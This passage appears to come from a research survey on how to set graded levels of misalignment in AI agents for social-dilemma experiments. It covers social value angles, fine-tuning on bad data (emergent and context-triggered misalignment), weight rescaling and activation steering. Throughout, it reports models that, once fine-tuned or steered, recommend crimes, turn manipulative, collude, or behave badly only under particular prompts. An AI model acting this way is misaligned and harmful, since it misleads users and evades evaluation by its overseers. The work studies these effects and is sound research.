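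McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but the advantage they found could come largely from the populations' average angle rather than from the mixture. The median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). However, the mixed populations had average angles from 15° to 75°, while the uniform ones had angles of 0°, 45° and 90°. The best Cleanup result came from mixed populations averaging 75°, and no uniform population had that angle. At 45°, the only average that both kinds share, their collective returns are close.

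The researchers also examined the agents in one successful mixed population per game, each with a mean target angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Over 100 episodes, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch (p = 0.006) and cleaned more of the river (p = 0.001). Their realised angles were also higher, although they acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. The realised angle is only a partial manipulation check because it is calculated from the game's rewards, which also depend on what the other four agents do.

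### The weighted sum in four games

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues used the weighted sum, which leaves θ as the only social setting. In three two-player games, they trained populations of four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. For a fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, they added a fifth agent at 90°. Half the training episodes paired agents with copies of themselves and half with other members of the population. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

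In the two-player games, agents walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold when they meet determines their payoffs. From the payoff tables, one can calculate the angle above which cooperating becomes the better reply.

| Game | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 33.7° | 14.0° |
| Chicken (the worst outcome is mutual defection) | 63.4° | −21.8° |
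| Stag hunt (cooperation pays best, but only if both do it) | −26.6° | 90° |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two of the agents have angles below both switch points and two have angles above both, with none in between. The experiment could therefore show two kinds of behaviour but not how one changes into the other as the angle varies. Madhushani and colleagues report that these agents learned only unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection.

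In the stag hunt, none of the four angles crosses a switch point, so every agent should match its partner's action. The angle still affects how likely the partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk. That probability is 68% at −15°, 50% at 0°, 18% at 60° and 11% at 75°. This fits the result that all the agents in a selfish comparison group learned to defect, while the mixed population included cooperators.

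Madhushani and colleagues report that behaviour became more altruistic as the angle rose in all three games. They write that the ratio of red to green tokens also increased, but under their own colour key that would mean more defection, so the colours are probably swapped. In Externality Mushrooms, agents with low or negative angles tended to eat the selfish red mushrooms and even orange ones, which reduce the eater's reward and destroy red mushrooms, while agents with high angles ate more green and blue ones. The angle's effect is hard to isolate because each agent trained with partners that had other angles and adapted to them.

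The researchers then trained a selfish newcomer against each finished population. In the stag hunt, a newcomer trained with the mixed population learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected, because unconditional partners gave it no reason to do anything else.

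## Fine-tuning dose and the share of bad training data

Reward weights and SVO angles are parameters in a formula that defines an agent's goals. Fine-tuning on bad examples uses no such formula, so after training a language model on harmful or wrong answers, the experimenter has to measure what it learned, which is often more than the examples contained.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers, such as recommending crimes, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that results from training on narrow bad data. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight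 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The broad effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content.

An OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, offers an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character would plausibly give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. The researchers found an internal feature of GPT-4o that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. This feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and strengthening it directly, a form of activation steering, made the original model misaligned.

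Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour.

### What counts as the dose

The contamination fraction is the share of fine-tuning examples that are harmful or wrong. Experimenters can vary this fraction, the number of bad examples, how many times the model trains on them, and how bad each one is. After training, they can also scale the learned change in the model's weights up or down. Studies often change several of these at once.

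If 5% of the examples in a training set of 6,000, a common size in this research, are bad, the set has 300 bad examples and 5,700 good ones. Raising the bad fraction to 25% adds 1,200 bad examples and removes 1,200 good ones, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Training on the 300 bad examples alone would keep their number the same but raise the fraction to 100%.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran an experiment of that last kind. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good advice mixed in, and about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on only a random 5% of those examples (295) produced a slightly higher rate. By contrast, in a sweep by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of 0% when 5% of its 6,000 examples were bad and the rest were good. The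 models, data and graders differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that good examples counteract bad ones.

One pass through 1% of the bad advice (59 examples) caused little misalignment. The small amount of training may explain this more than the small number of examples. In batches of 16, 59 examples allow only about four updates to the model, all within the first ten, when the learning rate was still rising. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the most influential 1% reproduced most of the misalignment from a full run, while the least influential 1% hardly raised misalignment.

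They estimated an example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model with the change that makes misaligned answers more likely. They then retrained the model on different selections of the data, 12 times each. Removing a random fifth of the bad advice barely affected the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Two sets with the same number of bad examples can therefore have very different effects. One selection of 5% of the data led to about 20% misaligned answers, and another led to as much as 60%.

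How bad an example looks is only a rough guide to its influence. A standard harmfulness classifier identified some of the influential examples but generally did worse than the influence scores. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong, often absurd advice. The scoring may partly explain this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

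Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains instead of one increased broad misalignment, even after allowing for the effects of combining separately trained changes and of using more varied data.

Dose could also be measured by how well the model has learned the training examples, instead of by the number of examples or passes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the training loss, which is lower when a model predicts the training answers better. In most of their runs, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and no schedule gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss.

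Even fine-tuning on good answers may cause some misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. A model fine-tuned on contaminated data should therefore be compared with one fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data, because a model with no fine-tuning would differ both in the bad data and in the fine-tuning itself.

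### Sweeps of the contamination fraction

Wang and colleagues fixed the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. They tested GPT-4o on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it didn't appear until 75% were bad, and the effect was mild.

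The internal feature changed much earlier than the misalignment score. With only 5% bad data, its activity rose substantially in both domains, while the score was still zero. The feature could serve as a measure of the lever's effective setting. It already shows an effect at 5%, where a response curve based on answers would be flat.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a larger sweep on the same model, also with 6,000 examples per run. The sweep covered coding, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the data bad. It tested obvious and subtle errors separately in every domain except coding, which made 35 combinations, each run with three random seeds. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when 10–25% of the data is bad.

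| Part of the paper | Performance in the trained domain | Moral alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Falls dramatically | Not affected |
| Results | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Discussion | Falls steeply | Misaligned and dangerous answers rise tenfold |
| Conclusion | Falls dramatically, even at 10% | Safety falls dramatically, even at 10% |

According to the graph captions, which fit the main results best, moral alignment changed noticeably only when more than 75% of the data was bad, and in coding it didn't change at all. The tenfold rise is hard to interpret because unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the same benchmark, and ten times that baseline would still be zero. The graphs also use the unmodified model for 0% bad data, so the change from 0% to 10% includes any effect of fine-tuning itself. These problems make the study poor evidence about low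 fractions of bad data.

In one of these studies, making 25% of the health advice data bad was enough to cause misalignment, while the other found no noticeable effect until the share passed 75%. Both used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. The threshold therefore depends on the dataset and scoring method, so an experimenter can't take it from one study and use it in another.

Honesty seems to suffer at lower fractions of bad data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that mixing 1–5% of bad samples into clean data caused substantial dishonesty, and that reducing the share from 50% helped only marginally. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a similar result where a 1% share of bad samples reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. The threshold may be lower partly because a model can become less truthful without giving the openly malicious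 answers that Wang and colleagues counted.

Papers also define the fraction differently. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed bad medical answers into two ordinary instruction datasets and defined its ratio relative to the ordinary data. A ratio of 50% therefore means one bad example for every two ordinary ones, or a third of the whole set.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

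A model can pass the standard questions and still behave badly when a prompt resembles its bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers, with insecure code making up 0% to 100% of the data. They trained three models for most of the mixtures. They asked each model eight general questions, 100 times each, with and without an instruction that made the task look like coding.

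| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding instruction, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding instruction, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, the misalignment rate barely changes as the fraction of bad data rises to 90%. With the coding instruction, the rate rises with the fraction, but very unevenly. Unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this instruction. Training on 20% bad data raised its rate to 22.3%, and going from 20% to 90% added only 2.7 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate rose by another 12.1 points over the same range. Evenly spaced fractions such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% would therefore produce four nearly identical versions of GPT-4o. Most of the useful settings for that model are below 20%, and models trained on 5% insecure code already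 showed the effect.

These results may help explain why the internal feature that Wang and colleagues tracked rose so early. At 5% bad data, a model may already have learned the bad behaviour without showing it on ordinary questions. Neither study measured both the feature and the context-dependent behaviour in the same models to test this.

The curves also differ across the eight questions, which the average hides. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate fraction of insecure code and then declined, and on others it appeared suddenly above a threshold. One question offered the model a single wish at any cost, and GPT-4o's misalignment on it fell over part of the range as the fraction grew. To check for noise, the researchers trained six models instead of three at 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. The fraction therefore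 passes the test for a graded lever on average but fails it on some questions.

The same pattern appeared in a dataset of recipes in which one type of dish was poisonous and the rest were safe. The models trained with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time to three of the questions that touched on the theme of the poisonous dishes.

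Two models trained on the same good and bad examples can also differ in misalignment if one was trained on them mixed together and the other in sequence. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code with 35 short training steps on good data. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good chat examples for the same purpose. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions, but it was about ten times as frequent with the coding instruction, at 0.41%.

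In a multi-agent simulation, this context dependence could lead an experimenter to mistake a change in the agents' behavior for an effect of the game. A harness that asks for answers in a code-like format might bring out misalignment that a plain-language version of the game would not. If the experimenter changes the format along with the rules, the agents may become more or less misaligned in practice even though their weights have not changed.

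### Rescaling the learned change

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An experimenter can train once and then apply only part of the change:

new weights = original weights + λ × learned change

The formula gives the original model at λ = 0 and the fully fine-tuned one at λ = 1. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) uses it with ten values of λ, from 0.1 to 1.0, to adjust how strongly a model adapts to specialised documents.

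Rescaling has a practical advantage over varying the contamination fraction. Each new fraction requires another training run, and random variation between runs can obscure the differences between levels. Rescaling produces every level from a single run, and therefore from the same data.

The best evidence that scaling the change learned in fine-tuning can produce intermediate dispositions comes from Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately towards the high and low ends of five personality traits, and applied each learned change at 20 scales from 0.1 to 2.0. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5 on a personality questionnaire given as an interview. The correlations between scale and score were above 0.9. At scales below 1, the scores lay between those of the original and fine-tuned models, and above 1 the trait became exaggerated.

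Equal steps in λ can have unequal effects even when the correlation is high. The original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, and the full low-agreeableness change (λ = 1) brought this down to 1.33. Doubling the scale could lower the score by only about another 0.2, since the lowest score in the experiment was 1.1. The model's behaviour still got worse between λ = 1 and λ = 2. Its output at λ = 1 described an interest only in people who could help it reach its goals, and at λ = 2 the output included a promise to use the reader and then discard them.

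The method also seems to work in only one direction. Subtracting a low-agreeableness change should make the model more agreeable, but in Sun and colleagues' table, agreeableness falls from 4.24 to 3.60. The scores for the other four traits are also below the original model's, although the text of the paper says that subtracting low-trait changes raised the scores. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction also damaged the model's general conversational ability.

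In *LARA*, Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) scaled a related kind of learned change, which adds a correction to the model's internal activations without changing its weights. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on code and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. One version applied corrections at six layers and the other at one.

| Scale | Six layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
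| 0 (original model) | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 (as trained) | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

Intermediate scales gave intermediate perplexity, but half the correction gave about 90% of the improvement. Both versions got worse at scales above 1. At a scale of 3, the six-layer version was far worse than the original model even on the kind of text it had trained on, while the one-layer version was back near its starting point. The safe range of scales therefore depends on where the correction is applied.

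Sun and colleagues also found that instruction-following stayed stable up to a scale of 2 for a single trait, but dropped when they combined all five traits and the scales added up to more than 2.

Perplexity measures how well a model fits a text, not its values, and Ekin and colleagues don't claim that a half-scale model behaves in a usefully intermediate way. None of these three studies rescaled a change learned from harmful data. Rescaling is a promising way to get finely spaced levels of misalignment, but someone would first have to show that a half-scale version of a misaligned model misbehaves more mildly, rather than giving mostly normal answers and a few fully malicious ones.

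### Changes in more than values

Fine-tuning on harmful data also makes a model's answers less consistent, as Costa and Vicente (2026) show in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They compared four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. Each version answered a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing 100 personas, repeating every question ten times.

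Personas gave more extreme answers after fine-tuning. Unmodified GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the six-point scale 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

The answers also became less stable. Costa and Vicente measure robustness as the inverse of the typical spread between repeated answers by the same persona to the same question. It fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, so the spread roughly quadrupled. Robustness also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. However, most answers that varied after secure code moved by a single point, while those that varied after insecure code often moved by two or more. In GPT-4o, repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question after insecure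 code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a deterioration in the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. It isn't a general loss of ability, since none of the models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test. All three versions of GPT-4o also answered every item correctly on a simple lookup task in the same format as the questionnaire.

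The study compared datasets rather than doses, but it includes some evidence that collapse grows with misalignment. In two Qwen models fine-tuned on four other datasets, the personas' average answers moved further apart as general alignment fell, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.96. Each correlation rests on only four points.

Many simulations give each agent a role in its prompt, and a contaminated model may play that role less consistently between runs. In a cooperation game, this could widen the spread between runs and push them towards full cooperation or full defection. The experimenter would then need more runs to distinguish the levels, and part of any effect on welfare could come from erratic play instead of worse goals. A questionnaire given to the same model would be a weak manipulation check, because the fine-tuning also changes how the model uses the answer scale.

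### Fine-tuning towards a stated utility function

Bad examples leave the agent's new goal unspecified. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* takes the opposite approach and starts from a formula:

utility = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy

κ is the weight the agent gives to acting as it would want everyone to act. The researchers trained one version of GPT-4o towards κ = 0 and another towards κ = 0.5, using 400 examples for each. The examples were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

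One of the test games pays each player 65 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. The training examples assumed that the other player cooperates 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection.

An agent that cooperates when it moves first has to decide whether to return cooperation when it moves second. By returning it, the agent loses 25 points in the 33% of cases where the other player has cooperated, an expected loss of 8.25. Across the two roles, the agent would get 130 points if both players returned cooperation (65 in each role) and 100 if both exploited it (90 in one and 10 in the other), a difference of 30. The agent should therefore return cooperation when 30κ is greater than 8.25(1 − κ), which means κ is above about 0.22. A similar calculation for the opening move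 gives a threshold of about 0.12.

| κ | Moving first | Replying to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Defect | Defect |
| 0.12 to 0.22 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Above 0.22 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The agent trained towards κ = 0.5 cooperated in both roles in all 50 sessions, which matches the prediction in the last row. The agent trained towards κ = 0 should have defected in both roles, but it always cooperated when moving first and always defected when replying, which is the pattern in the middle row.

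The researchers also estimated κ from the agents' choices in several games. The estimate was 0.05 for unmodified GPT-4o, 0.17 for the agent trained towards 0 and 0.41 for the one trained towards 0.5. Training towards 0, the purely selfish target, therefore raised κ slightly instead of lowering it. The researchers suggest that this agent's training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best move. The two agents' targets differed by 0.5, but their estimated values differed by about 0.23. The estimate of 0.17 fits the middle row, but this may be a coincidence because the researchers calculated it using the agents' reported beliefs, which differed from those in the training examples.

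Even so, a general habit of cooperating would not explain how the agents responded to payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation yields only 45 in each role, or 90 over both, which is less than the 100 from exploiting each other in turn. The moral agent returned cooperation in only 32% of that game's sessions.

This method makes the intended goal explicit, so the experimenter can calculate where behaviour should change and check the result against that value, which isn't possible with contaminated data. The moral agent's prompt also stated its value of κ, so training on many values might produce one model whose κ can be set in the prompt. Only two targets were tested, so it is unknown whether the effective κ would rise smoothly between them.

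### Fine-tuned agents in social dilemmas

No published study appears to have varied the share of bad data in agents' training and measured their cooperation in a social dilemma at each level. The studies that varied this share tested one model at a time by asking it questions. The studies that put fine-tuned agents into games, such as the one by Piche and colleagues, compared a few types of training.

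*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) comes closest to a comparison of degrees. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude, either untrained or after training by one of two methods meant to discourage collusion. In one of the easier settings for collusion, untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for agents trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and 35.7% for agents trained with reinforcement learning. This gives three levels of collusion, but they don't form a dose scale because they come from different training methods.

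The levels also changed during the game. When collusion was easy, early successes encouraged other agents to join in, and the collusion rate rose over the three rounds despite the training. Measuring an agent's disposition before such a game may therefore show only how it starts to play.

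## Activation-steering strength

An experimenter can change an agent's degree of misalignment by adjusting one number, the steering coefficient. This needs no new training run, unlike changing the share of bad training data. The coefficient can take any value, but the agent's behaviour changes in step with it over only part of that range.

### Finding and applying a direction

At each layer of a language model, every word or word fragment has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers build on. To find a direction for a trait, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that show the opposite. They average each group's activations at one layer and subtract:

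direction = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

While the model generates new text, they add a multiple of this direction at the same layer:

steered activation = activation + coefficient × direction

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If altruistic responses average (7, 8) and selfish ones (5, 8), the direction is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it with a coefficient of 3 turns an activation of (6, 8) into (12, 8). A negative coefficient subtracts the direction, which should make the model less altruistic.

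*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used this method to steer Qwen 2.5-7B in economic games. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping co-workers. Qwen answered each under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They steered at layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

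### What a coefficient measures

In the two-number example, the activation (6, 8) has a length of 10 and the direction has a length of 2. A coefficient of 3 therefore pushes the activation by 6, or 60% of its length. At a layer where the activation is (60, 80), with a length of 100, the same coefficient pushes it by only 6%. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, expresses this as

relative strength = |coefficient| × length of the direction / typical length of an activation

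Steering coefficients can differ greatly between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models to agree less readily with users. Every direction had a length of 1, but they used coefficients of up to 2,000 for most directions in Gemma 2 27B and only up to 200 in Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are smaller.

Unscaled coefficients can also distort comparisons between models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* With a fixed coefficient, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the same coefficient moved the activations by 12% to 27% of their length, with no clear relation to model size. When Wu and colleagues scaled the coefficient to the activations' length and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, they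 found no significant trend, although their data could not rule out a moderate one. The lack of scaling was only part of the problem, since correcting either the choice of layer and strength or the measure of the effect also removed the trend.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push to the activation it changes and tests strengths from 0 to 1. On this scale, even 1 can be far too strong. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the steering directions had lengths of 33 to 59. A strength of 1 would have moved activations about seven times as far as the natural difference between the two kinds of example. The researchers expected this to break the model's output, so they rejected the scale.

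Comparing the push with the activation's length shows how much it disturbs the model, and comparing it with the direction's length shows how far it goes beyond differences that occur naturally. Readers can convert between the two scales if a study reports both lengths. Sun and Zhang multiply the unscaled average difference, so a coefficient of 3 moves the model's activations three times as far as the average gap between its altruistic and self-interested answers. That coefficient applies only to that direction, at that layer of that model.

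Steering different layers at the same relative strength doesn't guarantee the same effect on behaviour, because layers differ in more than the size of their activations. Wu and colleagues found that, even after scaling, the effect varied sharply by layer and was strongest in the later layers.

### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang tested coefficients from −5 to 5 in six games.

| Game | What the model decides |
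|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give to a player who has no say |
| Ultimatum | How to split $100, when both get nothing if the other player refuses |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send to a player who receives three times that amount and may return some |
| Apology | How much to pay a player whom the model earlier caused to lose $100 |
| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a lake that collapses if two players take more than 100 |
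| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect |

In the Dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 without steering and $55 at a steering coefficient of 3. Offers also rose in the Ultimatum and Apology games. The rater's altruism scores rose too, with most of the increase between coefficients of 0 and 3. They rose fastest in the prisoner's dilemma, but the model has only two options in that game, so the scores mainly reflect how often it cooperated.

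Negative coefficients had weaker and less regular effects. Choices became slightly more selfish as the coefficient fell to −2, but below that, offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Even so, the model's reasoning became more calculating. In the Dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at −3, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

The model's words and choices also diverged under positive steering. In the Apology game, altruism ratings tripled as steering strength rose from 0 to 5, while the amount offered rose by only half. A manipulation check based on the ratings would therefore have overstated the change in the model's offers.

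The gap was wider for a second trait, forgiveness, which Sun and Zhang tested in eight scenarios with coefficients from −3 to 3. Positive steering made the responses sound more forgiving in every scenario, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games. In the trust scenarios, where the other player had previously kept everything the model sent, the strongly steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a small sum, around $30, as a careful first step. The unsteered model more often sympathised with the other player or focused on the possible gains from investing.

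A smaller payment might still be forgiving if the alternative is to send nothing, so the amount sent is an imperfect measure of forgiveness. But payoffs depend on the amount, so agents steered towards forgiveness in this way could lower collective welfare in a simulation while their messages sounded more generous.

Steering may also change how an agent expects others to behave. Sun and Zhang built a separate direction for expecting other players to be altruistic, and it changed the model's predictions about them more than the original altruism direction did. But the two directions overlapped, so an agent steered towards altruism might cooperate partly because it expects its partner to be more altruistic, which is a change in belief rather than in values.

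The study tested one small model and used GPT-4.1-mini both to rate its responses and to extract its decisions. The small model made single decisions about partners who existed only in the prompt, so the results show how a steered agent chooses, but not how a group of steered agents would affect one another over many rounds.

### Whether reversed altruism is selfishness

Reversing a direction that makes a model more altruistic may not make it more selfish. Sun and Zhang suggest that the two traits may lie along different directions. They also note that, without steering, the model's answers and activations were much the same whether the prompt encouraged self-interest or gave no instruction. Either the model was already self-interested by default, or the direction doesn't capture what selfishness adds.

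Part of the rise below −2 could also be noise. If strong steering makes the amounts partly random, the average will move towards the middle of the $0 to $100 range, which is well above the baseline of $15. Steering with a random direction of the same length would help test this, but Sun and Zhang don't report doing so.

Steering made another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either more or less generous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, compared the model's activations when the prompt called it "generous" with those when the prompt called it "selfish". They built the steering direction only from components that distinguished the two consistently across different wordings. In the Dictator game, positive coefficients moved giving steadily towards an equal split, and negative ones moved it towards zero. The same direction also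 worked in a trust game, where the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at a coefficient of 1 and 2.8% at −1.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, the reversal appeared only below −2, whereas the trust-game results come from coefficients of 1 and −1. Llama also had much more room to become selfish than Qwen, which started out giving $15 out of $100. With a neutral prompt in the Dictator game, Llama gave 46.4%, close to the 49.1% it gave when called generous and far above the 22.1% it gave when called selfish. The measurements differed too. The Llama study calculated the average gift from the probabilities of valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so it would not have detected a deterioration in the rest of the text.

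Kelkar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with other traits. Steering towards the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate made both models less likely to agree with a user's stated opinion. Steering towards conformist roles, such as peacekeeper and collaborator, did not reliably make them more likely to agree. The sign of the coefficient that reduces agreement can also differ between models. Steering towards the role of scientist reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from that role did.

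Experimenters therefore can't label a scale from −5 to 5 "very selfish" to "very altruistic" without checking the effect of steering on each side of zero. To get several degrees of selfishness, they may need a separate direction, built by comparing selfish responses with the model's ordinary ones.

### The rise and fall of the effect

Even in the direction that works, stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the trait. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tested five strengths on Qwen3.5-27B, with 313 prompts at each, and counted a response as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. The rate of misaligned responses peaked within a narrow range of strengths.

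| Strength | Coherent responses | Qualifying responses | Qualifying share of all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | not listed | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | not listed | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The rate was highest at a strength of 2.5, although the true peak could be anywhere between 2 and 3. Most of the rise happened between 2 and 2.5, so an experimenter who wanted evenly spaced levels of misalignment would need several settings in that range. Testing only whole-number strengths would have missed the peak and given a highest rate of about 13%.

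The overall rate fell after strength 2.5 because few responses were still coherent, not because the model became better behaved. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent responses (63%) qualified, compared with 1 in 313 at strength 1. A rate of about 13% could come from a mostly coherent model at a strength between 2 and 2.5, or from a mostly incoherent one at 3. Anyone matching a steered agent to a prompted one by this rate alone could pick the wrong setting.

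The location of the peak also depends on which layers researchers steer. At strength 3, the qualifying share was 33.5% with one set of layers and 0.3% with another, though the second set also had fewer layers.

Other studies report the same rise and fall. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and began to decline earlier than writing styles and stock characters such as pirates. Wu and colleagues also found a rise and fall after scaling the steering strength to the size of the activations, so raw coefficients alone do not explain it.

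*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses a simplified language model to explain mathematically how the steering coefficient affects word probabilities. As the coefficient grows, the combined probability of all the words related to a concept follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising quickly and levelling off. The probabilities of most individual words instead rise and then fall, until a few words dominate the output. Tests on eleven real models mostly matched these predictions, except in some cases where punctuation dominated the output.

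The S-shaped curve and the peak are compatible because they describe different measurements. A text that repeats a few words about joy may count as containing the concept, but it answers the question poorly and would fail a test that also requires coherence. The curve may also start flat because low strengths change word probabilities but leave the affected words too unlikely to appear often in sampled text. Measuring the probabilities directly could therefore detect a change in the effective setting before the agent's behavior changes.

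The same analysis shows that steering always reduces predictive accuracy. For small coefficients, the loss grows with the square of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient cuts the loss to about a quarter. At very large coefficients, the output no longer depends on the prompt. In a game, a language-model agent learns the payoffs from its prompt, so an agent steered that strongly would play the same way under every set of rules. A factorial experiment would then wrongly suggest that the rules had stopped mattering. A milder version of this problem could appear at lower strengths, since the relevance of responses fell steadily in Bas and Novak's experiment.

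### Random directions, coherence and competence

A change in behaviour after steering might come from the trait or simply from disturbing the model. Researchers can separate the two by steering equally strongly in random directions. Kelkar and colleagues used ten random directions for each model. They measured the difference in log probability between the answer that agrees with the user and the one that doesn't. The table shows how steering changed this difference, with the standard deviation across the random directions in brackets.

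| Direction | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 (0.15) | −0.76 (0.91) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |

Steering in random directions had little effect in Gemma. In Qwen it produced, on average, between a third and almost half of the effect of the chosen roles, though some random directions had much larger effects than others. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the whole change in Qwen to the roles.

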